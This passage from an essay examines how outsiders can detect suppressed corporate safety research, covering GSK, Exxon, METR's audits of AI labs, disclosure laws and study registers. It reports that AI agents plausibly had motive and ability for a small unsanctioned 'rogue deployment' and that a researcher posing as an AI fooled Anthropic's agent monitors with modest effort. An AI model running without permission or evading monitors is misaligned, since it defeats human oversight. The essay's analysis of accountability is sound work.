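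It is less clear that GSK withheld its own analysis. On June 1, 2007, the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s editors referred to a GSK analysis of ischaemia that was on the company's website. If GSK had posted it before Nissen and Wolski's paper appeared, an outsider could have found it, and the main complaint would be that the company did too little to warn doctors and patients.

Emails that the committee released in July 2010 come closer to proof of suppression. Good Morning America (2010) reported that GSK officials had suggested that certain unfavourable studies should "never see the light of day to anyone outside of GSK". GSK (2010) replied that the committee had cherry-picked from 14 million pages. It said it had given the FDA the data from two of the three disputed studies in 1999, and that both studies were also on its public register. It described the third as a small, short study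 of blood fats that did not measure heart attacks. If GSK is right about the two studies, the FDA already had their data, though doctors may not have known about them.

### Exxon

Exxon published some of its climate research at the time, though the research is often cited as a case of hidden knowledge. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected 16 projections of global temperature that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of them were consistent with later temperatures, depending on the method of comparison. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in academic and government projections.

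Exxon's warming projections came from seven internal memos written between 1977 and 1985 and five peer-reviewed publications from 1985 to 2003. Most of the projections used models that Exxon's scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academics. One of the most accurate was in a 1985 publication that anyone could read. Exxon withheld some documents, including a 1982 briefing for managers marked proprietary, but its basic finding about warming was public.

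Exxon is accused mainly of contradicting its own scientists in public. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to "make reasonable predictions", although Exxon's scientists had been reporting such predictions for more than 20 years. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent".

An outsider could have found much of this contradiction by comparing the company's scientific papers with its public statements. The internal memos also showed that staff had told managers the same thing years before the first of those papers. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their selection of documents. Others can repeat the comparison because the documents are in public archives, including one that ExxonMobil provides.

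The same method works for AI companies. If a system card reports that a model often misleads its users and an executive tells a legislature that there is no evidence of this, outsiders can see the conflict without a leaked file. The conflict would show that the company was willing to misdescribe its own research, which makes selective publication more believable, though it would not reveal an unpublished study.

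### Why famous cases are a poor guide

We can't infer from these cases how often companies suppress studies. Courts, journalists and legislators seek files when they suspect wrongdoing, and historians write about the archives in which they find something. Suppose 1,000 companies have published nothing about some risk, and 100 of them have suppressed a study of it. If investigators open the files of 40 of those 100 companies, but only nine of the other 900, then 82% of the companies whose files were opened will have suppressed a study, compared with 10% of all 1,000.

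Companies that studied nothing are especially easy to overlook. They have no memos about results, no arguments over whether to publish and no abandoned drafts, so there is little for a lawyer to request or a researcher to quote. Even when investigators open such a company's files, they can't easily show that no study existed, because one might be in a folder nobody searched. A paper reporting that an archive contained nothing would also be hard to publish.

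Also, nobody has measured how often each sign appears at companies that suppressed nothing. Famous scandals supply only the rate at companies that did suppress something, and a likelihood ratio needs both. If researchers left angrily before ten well-known scandals, we can conclude little from this until we know how often researchers leave angrily anyway. The antidepressant trials are an exception, because the FDA's files include both published and unpublished trials.

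Avandia shows that how a company treats its critics can be a misleading sign of whether it has something to hide. After Buse spoke publicly about the drug's heart risks, GSK executives called him a "renegade", complained to his superiors and threatened to sue him, according to the Senate Finance Committee's staff. GSK also telephoned the University of Pennsylvania about two doctors who were preparing to report that a patient taking Avandia had suffered liver failure. Both doctors now think the drug probably does not harm the liver.

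Tachi Yamada, the executive who made those calls, denied trying to intimidate anyone. The doctors found the calls highly unprofessional, and one said the experience had put them off ever working for a drug company. Whatever GSK intended, it contacted critics' employers about a risk that its own later analyses supported and also about a liver risk that was probably not real. An outsider who treated pressure on critics as proof of a hidden study would have been wrong about the liver risk.

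Hindsight also makes the signs look stronger. Someone who knows how the Avandia story ended will pick out Buse's warnings, the refused data and the remark about 1.12. A fair test would record such signs at many companies, including ones that nobody suspected, before opening their files.

### Combining several signs

Without measured rates, an outsider can still work out what a set of signs would imply under stated assumptions. The ratios below are illustrative, not estimates from data. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that an AI company has suppressed a study of some risk at 25%, and the chance that it has no study at 75%. The outsider then learns that a senior researcher has left and that a company document mentions an unreleased study. Assume the departure is 1.5 times as likely if the company has suppressed a study as if it has none, and the mention is 8 times as likely.

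A 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. If the signs are independent, the outsider multiplies those odds by 1.5 and by 8, which gives 12 to 3, or an 80% chance.

But the two signs may come from a single event. For example, the document may be the researcher's farewell message, which mentions her unfinished study of lonely users. Only someone who was leaving would have written it, so her departure adds no evidence once the outsider has read it. The odds are then 8 to 3, or 73%. The difference is small here only because the departure was weak evidence. Counting the mention twice because two newspapers quoted the same message would wrongly raise the odds to 64 to 3, or 96%.

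The starting probability makes a larger difference. Someone who based it on famous scandals would probably start too high. If the outsider starts at 5% instead of 25%, the same two signs raise the estimate to 39% when they are independent and to 30% when the departure adds no information.

So far, the calculation has left out the possibility that the company ran a study and withheld it for an innocent reason, such as a poor response rate or lack of time. Suppose the original 75% consists of a 25% chance of such a study and a 50% chance of no study. An innocently withheld study is as likely to be mentioned as a suppressed one, so its ratio is also 8, but we assume it makes a departure no more likely than usual. The outsider multiplies each starting figure by its ratios, getting 300 for suppression (25 × 1.5 × 8), 200 for innocent withholding (25 × 8) and 50 for no study, and then divides each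 by the total of 550.

| | Suppressed study | Study withheld for an innocent reason | No study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two explanations, before any signs | 25% | – | 75% |
| Both signs, independent | 80% | – | 20% |
| Both signs, but the departure adds nothing | 73% | – | 27% |
| Three explanations, before any signs | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Both signs, independent | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Both signs, but the departure adds nothing | 44% | 44% | 11% |

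The chance of suppression falls from 80% to 55%, although the signs and the outsider's starting estimate of 25% are the same. The chance that the company has some kind of study is 91%. The mention was strong evidence only that a study existed. It is about 2.4 times as likely under suppression as under the other two explanations combined, not 8 times.

The probability of suppression falls further if innocent withholding is more common than this. Suppose the outsider starts with a 25% chance of suppression, 50% of innocent withholding and 25% of no study. After the two independent signs, the chance of suppression is 41%, and innocent withholding is the most likely explanation at 55%.

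More evidence that the study exists would barely raise the chance of suppression, because it supports innocent withholding just as much. In the example that ended at 55%, a second, independent mention with a ratio of 8 would raise the chance only to 59%. A sign of motive could raise it far more, even with a lower ratio. If a former manager said that an executive blocked the paper because of its findings, and that statement were four times as likely under suppression as under either of the other explanations, the chance would rise from 55% to 83%.

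## Examination by outsiders with access to company records

The public did not learn what drug, sugar and oil companies had found until investigators opened their files, often decades later. Some AI companies now let outside examiners read internal records while the research is still current.

An examiner can ask for a list of every study the company has begun on a risk, including unfinished ones, and read the results. She can ask whoever ended a study why. If the company won't let her publish something, she may still be free to tell readers that it is missing.

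If an examiner looks for a study and finds none, that is also stronger evidence that none exists than the company's silence is. In the uniform model of disclosure, a company that starts with an even chance of having a study still has a 29% chance after it stays silent. If an examiner who would find nine in ten such studies then finds none, the chance falls to 4%. But this assumes that the company isn't steering her away from the study. She can't compel testimony or search a folder that nobody mentions to her.

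### METR's examination of four companies

In early 2026 METR, the non-profit where Tom Cunningham now works, examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could deliberately cause harm there. Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR, says METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one of more than 300 pages. According to METR's announcement, reposted by backlist as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

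Under these terms, a company could keep an embarrassing incident out of the public report, but it couldn't make METR soften a conclusion based on that incident. If a conclusion looks harsher than the published evidence supports, METR may have relied on unpublished evidence.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's evidence included incidents that companies had reported to it privately, as well as "noteworthy absences of evidence". For example, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Never having heard of such a case would be weak evidence for a member of the public, but it was stronger evidence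 for METR because companies were reporting incidents to it, though they may have missed or withheld some.

Access also lets an examiner run new tests. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors, the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so current models would find this very hard. If a company has never studied a question like this, an examiner with access can test it instead of only reporting the gap.

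### What a redaction shows

In its next large assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

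For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The evaluators write that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

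An acknowledged redaction makes it almost certain that evidence exists, because the examiner has seen it. But it doesn't show that the company had studied the question. METR worked partly from ordinary business data, such as headcount, and some of the redacted evidence may be data that nobody at Anthropic had analysed for this purpose.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is plausible, since rivals would like to know how it speeds up its research. A company trying to hide bad news would also be unlikely to let METR publish the alarming conclusion and remove only the details. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether METR chose the right one.

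A committee of the British House of Commons has tried to get the missing evidence. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, dated December 4, 2026, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf to supply the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets but argued that Anthropic could still show them to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. If Anthropic refuses again, fear of competitors can explain the refusal only if the company thinks the committee might leak the material.

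METR also found that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

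In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the sentence left out the doubt that Anthropic's staff had included in the private version, so this was a mild case of partial release. No one could have detected the omission from the public report alone.

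Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had called the August report moderately good news "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR could test that presumption for one section because it had both versions, and it found a small omission.

### How the terms of access matter

METR worked under different terms in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact or veto their review. They reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

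A statement that the company redacted nothing is less reassuring when the company can also block publication. If a company commissions ten reviews on these terms and vetoes the two worst, the public sees eight reviews, each truthfully stating that the company redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues expected future work to have different terms, and they at least disclosed the company's veto power, so readers could allow for it.

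An examiner can also identify unpublished work without revealing its contents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, reports that the company relied on internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how its staff used its models. Anthropic had published only summaries of the results. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest, but outsiders now know to ask for the survey.

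All this access is voluntary. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A month earlier, it had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Refusing one examiner is therefore weak evidence that a company has something to hide, since it may welcome another.

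METR accepts no payment for these assessments, but it needs companies to give it access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three concerned DeepSeek's and Qwen's models. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has some reason to avoid offending them, even if it never acts on that reason.

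### What the law requires

By December 2026, California and the European Union had rules in force for developers of the most advanced models, and New York's were due to take effect within weeks.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must report | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, with each new frontier model; summaries of any assessment of such risks from internal use, sent to a state office, normally every three months | Covers safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law |
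| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and since amended; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California's, but serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days | None of its own, but the state's general whistleblower law applies |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2, 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026 | Test results and assessments of systemic risks, to the Commission's AI Office | The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the Act |

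Much of this information goes to officials rather than the public. California exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law, and developers that follow the EU code send their full reports to the AI Office. The public may therefore see no disclosure from a company whose findings a regulator already has.

Developers that sign the voluntary EU code must assess whether their models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, assist serious cyberattacks, escape human control or manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI has signed, so it should have assessed manipulation for its newest models, although it dropped persuasion from its own Preparedness Framework in 2025. If it publishes nothing on large-scale manipulation, an outsider has more reason to suspect that it withheld an assessment than that it never studied the risk.

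No such inference is possible for loneliness, which falls far below California's threshold for catastrophic risk. The EU code also calls for developers to look for other systemic risks, and a regulator might argue that widespread loneliness is one, but the code doesn't specifically require anyone to test for it.

None of these laws expressly requires a developer to report a study that it stopped. A developer could argue that California's duty to summarise "any assessment" does not apply to a trial it abandoned partway through. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, which might include records of an abandoned trial, but officials would first have to suspect that the trial had taken place.

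Under SB 53, a developer that removes trade secrets or security details from a document it must publish has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away. It must also keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, and the full text still exists if someone investigates during that time.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and only when they go to managers or to state or federal authorities. A researcher who took information to a journalist or to METR would not be protected. A researcher who told the authorities that an executive had blocked her trial on loneliness would also not be protected, unless the company had broken the law. She might have to use other laws, as Meta's researchers did when they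 filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Registers, audits and lists of untested risks

A register could provide what these laws don't, a list of what each company has studied. The company would enter every safety study when it began, before anyone knew the result, as drug companies do with their trials. The entry would remain if the study ended early or never came out. The invented companion-chatbot company's register might look like this:

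| Question | Begun | Status | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do heavy users see less of their friends? | March | Stopped in week five | Cost |
| Do reminders to take a break reduce late-night use? | May | Published | – |
| Does the chatbot make anxious users more anxious? | June | Finished, unpublished | Too few participants |
| Do teenagers become more attached than adults? | – | Not studied | No reliable data on age |

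The idea in the last row is for the company to state which risks it has not tested. At present a company can avoid the subject, but if it writes "not studied", a former employee or a court could show that claim to be false. US consumer protection law already prohibits deceptive statements to customers. Nobody could list every untested risk, so a regulator might set 50 questions each year and require an answer to each.

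A register would show whether a study exists but not why it stayed private. If a company gives "cost" as its reason for stopping a trial in week five, that may be true, or the company may have stopped because the early figures looked bad. An auditor could find out by reading those figures and the emails about them.

Auditors would also have to check that the register was complete. Suppose a company ran 200 safety projects last year and left ten off its register. An auditor who used payroll and computing records to pick 30 of the 200 at random would have an 81% chance of catching at least one of the ten. If the company had left off only one, the chance would be 15%. Random checks would therefore deter a company from routinely hiding studies, but they would usually miss a single suppressed one. An auditor would be more likely to find that one by choosing a subject on which the company had been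 oddly quiet and examining all the records on it.

The rules would also have to define what counts as a study. AI companies test their products constantly, and a register that listed every comparison of two button designs would be useless. The register might cover only projects with a written plan to measure harm to people or a model's dangerous abilities. Some managers would then stop writing plans, so auditors would need to look for informal projects too.

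### Objections

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. She points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that are straightforward to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. She wants the evidence itself to be public, so that safety standards don't have to rest on judgments nobody else can inspect. These gaps are a serious problem for an auditor who has to certify that a model is safe. They matter less for a register, because an auditor can confirm that a survey took place in June without knowing how to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

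A more practical difficulty is the time this work takes. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and covered one subject, and company staff have to spend time on such work as well. An essay on LessWrong, *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides*, predicts that if regulators tie more duties to each model release, companies will press safety staff to rush the work and do it badly. Scheduling examinations at fixed intervals would avoid some of this. METR also thinks that, for misalignment, periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than assessments tied to each public release. A register entry would need only a few lines, and auditors could visit each company once a year.

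Publishing some studies could be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, warns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that reports on a model's biological abilities may draw attention to ways of misusing it. It proposes three tiers of reporting, with only part of the information going to the general public. A register could similarly have a vague public entry ("biological risk, finished, withheld for security") and a precise one for officials. Companies might then mark embarrassing studies as dangerous, so someone with clearance would have to check a sample of the withheld studies.

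Companies can make a similar case for protecting trade secrets, as Anthropic did over METR's report. A study's title alone may tell a rival what a company is working on. Most titles would be harmless to publish after a year or two, and an auditor could see them in the meantime. Studies of how products affect users rarely need such a delay, since a rival would gain little commercially from learning that a company had measured users' loneliness.

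The hardest objection to outside examination is that companies might study risks less. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* reports that METR raised this objection in a 2025 proposal and suggested letting companies share some findings only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Companies would then have less to lose from a bad result.

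A public register alone could make this problem worse. Once people know that a company has finished a study, they will take its silence about the result as bad news, as they would with Grossman's seller who has counted the apples. A company that expects a bad answer might therefore prefer never to start the study. The list of untested risks reduces that incentive, because "not studied" would also be embarrassing, especially if a competitor had published an answer to the same question. For the most serious risks, a regulator could make the study compulsory.
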